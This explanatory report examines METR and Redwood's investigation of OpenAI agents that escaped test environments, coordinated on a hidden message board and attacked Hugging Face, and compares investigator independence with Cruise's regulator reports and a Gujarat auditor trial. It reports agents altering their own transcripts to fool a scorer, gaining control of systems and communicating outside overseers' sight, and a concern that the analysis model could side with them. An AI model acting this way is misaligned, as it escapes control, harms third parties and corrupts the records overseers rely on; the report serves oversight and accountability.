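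Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the idea that trade secrets justify such limits. She told The Indian Express that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison applies more to the redactions and the thirty-excerpt limit than to the dates, for which OpenAI gave other reasons.

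OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. A spokesperson said the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry" and that OpenAI would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. The investigators thought it very valuable to begin work while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and they found its researchers forthcoming during an unusually busy period. They say OpenAI's willingness to share broader datasets greatly strengthened the report.

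In a footnote to their report, the investigators write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

An investigator can report every finding accurately and still soften the tone or give in on a borderline redaction. OpenAI's feedback led to corrections and to edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers can't tell how much difference this made, because the earlier drafts aren't public. The published report still contains much that is uncomfortable for OpenAI, which suggests that the effect on the main findings was small. Pressure from a developer would be harder to resist if the developer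 disputed a central conclusion, but nothing in the footnote suggests that this happened here.

Cotra was one of the people who benefited most from OpenAI's cooperation, but she agrees with the critics on the main point and doesn't think the arrangement is good enough. Jackson and Ford quote her as arguing that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in outside investigators or share data voluntarily.

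Editing took up part of the four-week investigation. The investigators submitted their last major draft on 19 August, three days after their last visit to OpenAI, and then spent most of a week exchanging edits and redactions with the company. Much of the time between visits also went into drafts based on data that the investigators had already told OpenAI was incomplete.

### OpenAI's own report

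OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It drew partly on the outside investigation, but the investigators didn't see it in advance, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI's report is less than half the length of theirs and covers the full two months in less depth.

OpenAI used it to admit failures that the outside investigators weren't allowed to examine. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and its agents also got into other third-party environments. Jackson and Ford report that one internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. Another found related activity on 27 June, after an automated security alert, and the outage in early July set off a security investigation.

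CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI thus accepts that its models were pursuing something it didn't want, and doesn't blame the incident only on weak barriers around them. These admissions make it harder to argue that OpenAI narrowed the outside investigation simply to hide its mistakes, but they don't show whether it admitted all of them. The security company CrowdStrike was helping OpenAI check its understanding of what the models had done on its network, but it was working as OpenAI's adviser.

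In the report, OpenAI states that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That claim would reassure customers, and it particularly needed an outside check. Wijk and colleagues thought it likely that the cybersecurity filters, which OpenAI had switched off for these tests, would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they couldn't test this because it was out of scope.

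In its plan of action, OpenAI promises tighter controls on its research network, regular security tests, monitoring of chains of thought, changes to how it trains models and a more centralised response to incidents. The network controls and security tests would make another escape harder whatever caused this one. Whether the changes to training will help depends on how the behaviour arose in training, which METR and Redwood had no chance to investigate.

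### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR agreed broader terms for its next incident investigation, into the breaches during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual consent. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. At OpenAI the investigators had six days and a fixed window of data, so these terms address two of the main complaints. METR could, for instance, look for earlier signs of the same behaviour, which would help it judge whether the breaches were part of a wider pattern.

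In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan used an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. In August, before METR had published anything, Anthropic staff found the missing set while gathering transcripts for METR's investigation. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

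Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The fourth incident is good evidence that outside scrutiny can improve a developer's own work, even when the developer still collects the data. It is also a reason for caution about supplied data, because Anthropic missed a breach in its July disclosure despite having full access to its own logs and every reason to get the disclosure right.

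METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on these incidents by early November. On 5 November it published a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this study is separate from the work on the hacking incidents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

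Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. That argument is much weaker for the transcript of a break-in, which reveals little about how to build a better model. The argument would apply again if METR traced the agents' behaviour to how Anthropic trains Claude.

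## How can an investigator tell whether supplied data is complete and accurate?

Supplied data can be faulty in four ways. The developer may never have made a record, may have lost it, may have left it out of what it handed over, or may hold an altered version. A legal right of access that let investigators choose what to read would largely prevent records from being left out, but it would do much less about the other three faults.

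### Records that don't exist

Some events leave no entry in a log. If an agent starts a script that posts messages by itself, the agent's transcript may show the command that started the script but none of the messages. Wijk and colleagues found a message posted about three and a half hours after the last entry in an agent's transcript. They couldn't tell whether the end of the transcript was missing or a script had kept running after the agent finished.

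A legal order can't produce a record that nobody made, so the only remedy is a rule, in force before the incident, about what developers must log. But investigators should be slow to accept that a record doesn't exist. OpenAI said it wasn't feasible to reconstruct the time of every action in the transcripts, yet it retrieved exact times for 20 actions when the investators wanted to test their own estimates, so the information evidently existed in some form for at least those 20. Investigators with a legal right to the data could have made OpenAI do more of this work, though it would still have taken time.

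The investigators tested their time estimates by hiding a known time and predicting it from the known times on either side, repeating this about 139,000 times. The estimates were good, with a median error of about 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions within five minutes, though the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence about stretches of a transcript with few of them, where the order of events is less certain.

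Other records were created but later lost. Each agent ran in a container, an isolated computing environment, and containers sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the most recent part of the transcript and of the agent's memory. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that it saw messages it had sent but didn't remember sending.

Wijk and colleagues calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the message board, but concluded that this was too high and lowered the estimate to 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower figure to protect its intellectual property, so readers can't check it. An unknown share of the transcripts also seems to end early. A large fraction of the agents in two batches stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

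An access right can't restore lost records unless a backup exists. A preservation duty would have come too late here, because resets erased records of activity while the attack was still under way.

### Records left out of the selection

OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. This kind of search can make the share of agents involved in an attack look higher than it was. In this incident, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board (58%) joined the attack on Hugging Face.

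Suppose a search for signs of intrusion finds 95% of the 700 attackers and also picks up 5% of the 500 agents that stayed out, because those agents mentioned Hugging Face in passing. The sample contains 665 attackers and 25 other agents, so an analyst who treated it as representative would conclude that 96% of agents attacked. If only 300 of the 1,200 had attacked, the same analysis would still give 86%. An investigator can use the sample to study how attackers behaved, but not to estimate how common attacking was.

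This is an illustration, not a finding of METR or Redwood. OpenAI's actual search was broader because one of the signs it looked for was the location of the message board, which agents could visit without attacking anyone.

Even the 58% figure depends on which agents an analyst counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. Wijk and colleagues also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and estimate that over 90% of them joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. The lowest figure is the most relevant to how often such a test leads to an attack, while the highest is the most relevant to what agents do once they are in contact with others. The investigators analysed only agents that had used the board, so they can't explain why most agents never used it.

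A legal right of access would fix this problem if investigators could write the search themselves, take every run between two dates, or select runs at random. But a badly worded order, such as one for "all records relating to the intrusion", could reproduce it, because the developer would have to run much the same search that OpenAI ran voluntarily.

### What Cruise told its regulators

A robotaxi crash in San Francisco shows that a company can leave out the most important part of an incident it is legally required to report. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

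Cruise spoke to three regulators the next day. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, gives the federal account. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) give the state accounts.

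| Regulator | What it learned from Cruise on 3 October | When it got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator | A spoken summary and a written report, neither mentioning the dragging, and a video that failed to play at that point | The same day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars | A video that ended when the car first stopped, according to the DMV | 13 October |
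| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services | A phone call describing a car that stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance | 19 October |

Cruise disputed the DMV's account. A spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the complete video several times at the meeting. The California Highway Patrol, which also attended, backed the DMV.

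The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the longer video. The Public Utilities Commission had already formally requested information, including video, on 5 October, and learned six days later that the DMV was seeking a longer version. Dilgassa (2023), an analyst at the Commission, stated in a sworn declaration that Cruise had never offered her the footage and had supplied it only in response to the request. But Cruise wrote in a blog post on 24 October that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video.

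The Commission made the request routinely, before it had any reason to suspect an omission. The request worked, although it took two weeks. This is fairly good evidence for requesting the raw record every time, not only when an account looks suspicious.

NHTSA's experience suggests that raw records alone may not be enough. The agency had the full video from the first day, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written report and didn't correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. A regulator can check a written report against a short video, but a misleading summary of a thousand long transcripts would be much harder to spot, even if investigators had the transcripts.

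On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and driverless testing. The California Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum allowed. Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to an earlier commission ruling. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, according to Chapman (2024) in *NHTSA*.

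In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false record to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets the government prosecute if the company breaks the terms. The three fines total about $2.1 million, and losing its permits almost certainly cost Cruise more.

The Commission's rules also cover companies that unintentionally mislead it by omission. That matters for AI incidents because a developer may leave out important transcripts through haste or a poor search. METR and Redwood had no comparable rule to rely on at OpenAI, so if they noticed that data was missing, they could only report it.

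### Tracing messages back to their authors

The DMV discovered the omission because another agency knew more than it did. Wijk and colleagues could compare two sources more systematically because they had a copy of the message board as well as the transcripts of the agents that had used it. If an agent's transcript was missing, its messages would still be on the board.

The check has four steps:

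1. Draw 100 messages at random from those that agents posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files.
2. Search every transcript for the action that wrote each message. An AI agent did this, with instructions to try other methods if its first search failed.
3. Sort the messages into those with a known author and action, those with only a known author, and those with neither.
4. Use the share with a known author to estimate how much of the board's activity came from agents in the dataset, and the share with a known action to estimate how much of that activity the transcripts actually record.

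An early version of this check exposed the gap in the first dataset. Of the 100 messages in that sample, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to their authors among the 285 transcripts. Because the sample is so small, the usual 95% range for three out of 15 is wide, from about 4% to 48%. The result suggested that only a minority of such messages could be traced, but the size of that minority remained uncertain.

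OpenAI then searched more thoroughly for the same 15 and found six, which weakened even that conclusion. It settled the question with a larger sample of 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face. It traced 25% of these and estimated the true share at roughly 30%, because the search had missed some matches. With 300 messages, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The investigators' method was right, but applying it on this scale took the developer's staff and access.

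For the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, the search found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages. It found a likely author, or a script by that author, for six more, and no author for the remaining one. (The rows of the breakdown in the appendix add up to 101, so it seems to contain a small counting error, but Wijk and colleagues give 93, six and one in the text.)

The missing six are mostly due to lost records. Some came from agents whose transcripts ended before they sent the message, and others from activity that a reset had erased. The investigators concluded that agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the data captured a bit over 90% of all activity on the board.

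A sample of 100 messages gives only limited support for the first figure. Even if the search had found an author for every message in the sample, the share of all messages with no author in the dataset could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from the "rule of three", which divides three by the sample size when a sample contains no failures. If 3% of all messages had no author in the dataset, the chance of drawing 100 that all did would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%.

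The rule doesn't strictly apply because there was one failure. The equivalent calculation for one failure in 100 gives an upper limit of about 4.7%, so the transcripts cover the writers of at least 95.3% of messages. The best single estimate is 99%. "Well over 95%" is therefore a reasonable judgement, but slightly stronger than the sample alone can guarantee. For the 93 messages with a known action, the 95% range is about 86% to 97%, which is consistent with "a bit over 90%" but also with a somewhat larger loss.

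These calculations assume that the AI agent matched messages to authors correctly. They also apply to messages, not agents. An agent that posted hundreds of messages had a good chance of appearing in the sample, but one that read the board and joined the attack while hardly posting had almost none. The dataset could lack a fair number of such agents without affecting the result much.

The check also can't measure activity that never reached the board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found this consistent with what they knew but didn't investigate it carefully. Agents also exchanged files on an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. Scans suggested these other channels carried a small minority of the communication, but the scans could cover only agents whose transcripts the investigators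 already had.

Finally, OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts. Tracing is good at finding honest mistakes, because a search that misses an agent's transcript is unlikely to miss its messages too, but it would be much weaker against a developer that removed the same agents from both. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, and it repeated the check itself when the result was unflattering. An investigator with direct access to the log store could rule out much of such tampering by collecting both datasets themselves.

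### Altered records

The tracing check can confirm that a transcript is present, but not that it is accurate. Agents had altered parts of at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed some cases that Wijk and colleagues knew about from other work. Every case they found was small and easy to recognise as a test.

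The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no case in which an agent said it was altering its transcript to mislead people. This difference matters when judging the agents' aims, but an investigator who relied on an altered passage would be wrong in either case.

Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler or larger alterations and found none. They argue that agents could hardly have gone from small tests to alterations that hid all trace of themselves without some cases in between, and they saw none. The argument is sensible, but it works best for the period they could study. OpenAI said that agents had gained wider control of the system behind the message board by 19 July, and it made its copy of the board on 20 July. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days, but they thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board much, because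 they had seen only failed attempts and little reason for agents to try.

The problem was already in the records when OpenAI collected them. A right of access would not fix it, because the developer would hand over the altered records in good faith. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

Investigators therefore need to check raw logs against records that the agent couldn't change. These can include a victim's server logs, or records from an internet provider or a separate monitoring system. The investigators could check at least one fact this way. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the agents' transcripts matched this date. This kind of check is harder for actions that stayed inside the developer's network, where every record may be on systems that the agents had reached.

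Developers could make later checks easier by sending a copy of each log entry, as it is written, to a store that no agent can reach. They could also record a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that no longer matches if anyone later edits the entry. Fingerprints can't show that an entry was accurate when it was recorded, so investigators would still need an outside source for the most important events.

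### Relying on the developer's model to read the data

Even complete and accurate logs would have been too long for three people to read. The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. A million tokens of English is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At only a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read.

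The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI for both the data and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the analysis. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the investigators warned this could weaken the investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol also searched for the authors in the tracing check, so its mistakes could have affected the estimate of how complete the data was.

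Wijk and colleagues give three reasons for caution. The first is that the analysis probably contains errors they never caught, since it took them some time to notice the incomplete chart and the invented differences between datasets. There were other problems too:

- GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, sorted the messages by the project they belonged to. It was unreliable at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators merged the two categories in their charts.
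- GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of how many agents were interested in altering their transcripts depended heavily on the instructions. A strict search gave at least 20%, and earlier, looser ones gave around 50%.
- A database of messages that GPT-5.6 Sol compiled from the transcripts came to about 110,000 entries, compared with just over 70,000 messages and files on the board, probably in part because it counted messages that agents had tried and failed to post.
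- When an analysis agent searched the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims didn't hold up.

The second reason is that the model's summaries may be biased, and the investigators often relied on them for events they didn't have time to check in the transcripts. The model tends to accept an agent's point of view, which would make the incident seem less alarming. The investigators also worry that it may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were, which would have the opposite effect. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming the truth is worse than the report.

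Third, GPT-5.6 Sol may have misled the investigators deliberately. During the incident, it had worked with other agents on activity it knew was unwanted. The investigators suggest that reading the transcripts could have made it more likely to side with those agents again.

They think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, and that better instructions could have prevented some of them. But for an incident of this size, investigators can realistically either use AI analysis that people check or read only a small fraction of the evidence.

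A second model from another company would be less likely to share an interest with the agents under investigation, though it might make similar mistakes. But OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its unredacted chains of thought. Investigators could avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on computers inside OpenAI's offices. They would need permission and enough computing power, and the model might be less capable. A statute that grants access to logs would also have to cover the use of outside tools. Otherwise, investigators could have a legal right to data that only the developer's own model can analyze in time.

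Investigators can measure how often a model is wrong, whichever one they use. Wijk and colleagues tested their estimated times against known ones, and a similar test would work for searches of behaviour. People could closely read a random sample of transcript passages, record what they find, and count how many of the same cases the model catches. The sample would have to include passages the model had passed over as unimportant, because any cases it missed would be in those passages.

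## Can investigators be independent when the developer sets the terms?

Checks like these can show an investigator that evidence is missing, but the investigator then has to be free to ask for it and to tell readers if the developer refuses. That freedom depends on the terms of the work, and six questions cover most of them:

1. Who chooses the investigators?
2. Who sets the scope?
3. Who picks the people they interview?
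4. Who pays?
5. Who edits the report?
6. Who can end the access?

An investigator can do well on some of these and badly on others. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI invited METR, set the dates and decided whether there would be another visit.

An investigator can be independent on all six when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are downloadable, as having had "no company involvement". It lists every test of an OpenAI or Anthropic model from March 2023 to September 2026 as a partnership. But a downloaded model comes without the developer's logs, so this kind of independence is of little use for explaining an incident inside the company.

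Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) ranks evaluations by independence from the developer and distinguishes third-party researchers from "second-party" evaluators, who work under contract. By that standard, METR and Redwood were probably second parties at OpenAI, even though OpenAI did not pay them.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access" to internal systems. Earlier evaluators had mostly tested the models they were given and reported the results. These "embedded evaluators" would also see how a company builds its models and makes decisions about them.

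Anthropic's first choice for embedded evaluation was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will be in charge of testing models and their safeguards. Embedded evaluators are to follow models through training and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

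OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards).
- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
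- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they compute, will monitor training runs and help to debug them.

Between these two announcements, on 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI later said its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. But the pledge left the main terms open, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists funding, level of access and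 reporting structure among the unanswered questions.

| Question | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the investigators? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Apparently each company |
| Who sets the scope? | Broad topics announced, details unsettled in September | Agreed with OpenAI in advance; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more | Safety practices in general |
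| Who picks the interviewees? | Evaluators are to speak directly to employees | OpenAI, for Apollo and Transluce; interviews aren't in METR's listed access | Open |
| Who pays? | Anthropic | Nobody pays Transluce, and METR's policy is to take no payment; unclear for Apollo and Goodfire | Open |
| Who edits the report? | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new firms | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential material | Open |
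| Who can end the access? | Unsettled | Transluce's access ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, unless OpenAI agrees to more | The companies, since the accord is voluntary |

All of these arrangements are for assessing models and safety practices in general, not for investigating particular incidents. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR had asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI and gave Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope it agreed with METR is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

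The assessors might still come across incidents. Apollo will examine OpenAI's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and will see monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. METR can search the records of the training run for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. But if either finds a break-in, its agreement gives it no evident right to investigate other models or dates. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The assessors' work does not include explaining the other 79 alleged incidents.

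### Payment and other business

Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, and Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already had a joint business group through a December 2025 partnership. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so if its evaluators reported a serious fault in Claude, their colleagues could lose sales.

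In an open letter, which Tom's Guide also describes, a group of evaluators argues that nobody should evaluate a lab from the inside while doing other major business with it. A company with a dedicated joint business group seems unlikely to meet that standard. The evaluation fee may be a smaller problem than the other business, since a company of Accenture's size could afford to lose one evaluation contract. Small assessors are more exposed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that they are vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the developers they evaluate.

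The best defence of choosing Accenture is its size. CNBC describes the existing field as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. A strict ban on commercial ties could exclude most of the firms large enough to staff several investigations at once. Anthropic also treats the current funding as temporary and hopes that state or pooled funds will eventually pay for this work. It has discussed pilots that METR and other non-profits would fund themselves.

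Among the groups working with OpenAI, Goodfire is the least like an outside auditor. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public has little reason to treat it as a check on the company.

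METR and Transluce avoid the problem of fees, but they still depend on the developer for computing power and access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and temporary workspace. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report at about the time it is negotiating access for its second. Declining payment doesn't remove the temptation to write a gentle report, though Transluce may resist it.

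### Interviews

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in the company before discussing anything substantive. That rule would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem without a manager finding out.

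Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an investigator might learn what staff knew about a problem and when. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

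OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October makes the restrictions more worrying. The company said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Thezvi writes that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, other employees may conclude that talking to an assessor is risky.

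Under terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo also can publish what approved employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule gives some protection against rumours and mistakes, but it makes the value of interviews depend on access to logs. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could use the monitor's records to establish this without OpenAI's confirmation.

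### Control over the report

OpenAI's November terms leave assessors freer to publish than some earlier agreements did. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about its June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. Under the November terms, Transluce has editorial control of its report, and Apollo says OpenAI can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

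Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications in the negotiations behind these terms, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

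Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by firms that are new to it, presumably including Faculty, while they learn how its models work. A right to approve is much stronger than a right to redact, because it lets the company block the whole report. A right to comment would be enough to correct a newcomer's technical mistakes, which is a reasonable aim.

Redaction can also remove much of what readers need. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Transluce can say publicly if restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also hears disputes about access, which is useful if managers don't cooperate, but it is still part of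 OpenAI's own governance.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. That restriction would be especially damaging in an incident investigation. An unreleased model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face case, so under Transluce's terms, Wijk and colleagues could have published almost nothing about how those agents behaved.

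### What negotiation can obtain

The case for negotiated access is strongest when the access is like an employee's. An evaluator who has spent months inside the company may already know which records exist, which team made a decision and whom to ask, while an investigator who arrives after an incident has to work this out. The evaluator may also have watched the model develop the behaviour in training, and legal demands for documents usually come too late for that.

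Employees are also likely to be more candid with a colleague than with a legal adversary. Once a company faces a hostile demand, its lawyers will probably want to prepare witnesses and attend interviews, and engineers may answer only what they are asked. An invited investigator can talk with them more informally, including about suspicions they are still unsure of. Von Arx, though critical of OpenAI's terms, makes a similar point about the value of talking to staff: "They help you find your blind spots."

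This argument works only if developers grant the access they promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Balesni recalls watching auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed to much more. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is one of the main things an embedded evaluator could do. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI was able to dictate different terms to each assessor.

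Measures that help developers trust investigators can also make investigations harder. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both measures would help protect trade secrets. But an engineer is unlikely to speak freely with a company observer present, and restricting evaluators to one lab at a time would leave fewer people available to investigate an incident elsewhere.

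OpenAI nevertheless admitted four outside teams, though no law required it to. Its November terms describe a first phase, and if the follow-up assessments are broader, negotiation will have worked better than its critics expect.

### The Gujarat experiment

We have good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors, although it comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants, run with the regulator.

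Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors. For plants in the treatment group, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff measured pollution again at a random sample of plants, to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

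The researchers also arranged independent measurements at control plants to check how reliable the old system was. Auditors had reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the independent measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just under the legal limit, where they would satisfy both the client and the regulator.

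Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. These more honest audits led the plants to reduce their pollution, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

The most direct lesson for AI is that a professional title and a reporting duty don't keep an auditor independent if it relies on the client for work. Accenture's position is closest to the control group's, because Anthropic chose it and pays it. The result is a strong reason to prefer the pooled funding that Anthropic says it wants, though it doesn't show that Accenture will mislead anyone. Accenture has a reputation to protect, and its work will attract far more attention than a routine pollution audit.

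The trial tested the four changes largely as a package, so its results don't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Repeat measurement may account for much of the effect, because an auditor who expects a check has a reason to be accurate whoever pays. AI investigations could adopt repeat measurement fairly easily. If the developer gave it access, a second team could read a random sample of the same transcripts and see whether it reached the same conclusions.

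Those conclusions would be harder to compare than pollution readings. Two engineers can measure particulates in the same way and compare the result with a legal limit, but two honest investigators can read the same chain of thought and disagree about whether an agent intended to deceive. A second team could reliably catch missing transcripts and wrong counts, but would be less reliable at catching judgments that were too lenient.

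Random assignment is also harder with so few organisations. OpenAI's four assessors have different specialities, so Goodfire couldn't simply replace METR. With only a few developers, the same evaluators would keep returning to the same companies and would still have reason to stay on good terms with them. Central payment would matter less for METR than for Accenture, because METR already refuses fees. METR still needs developers to grant it access, and a central fund couldn't secure that if a developer said no.

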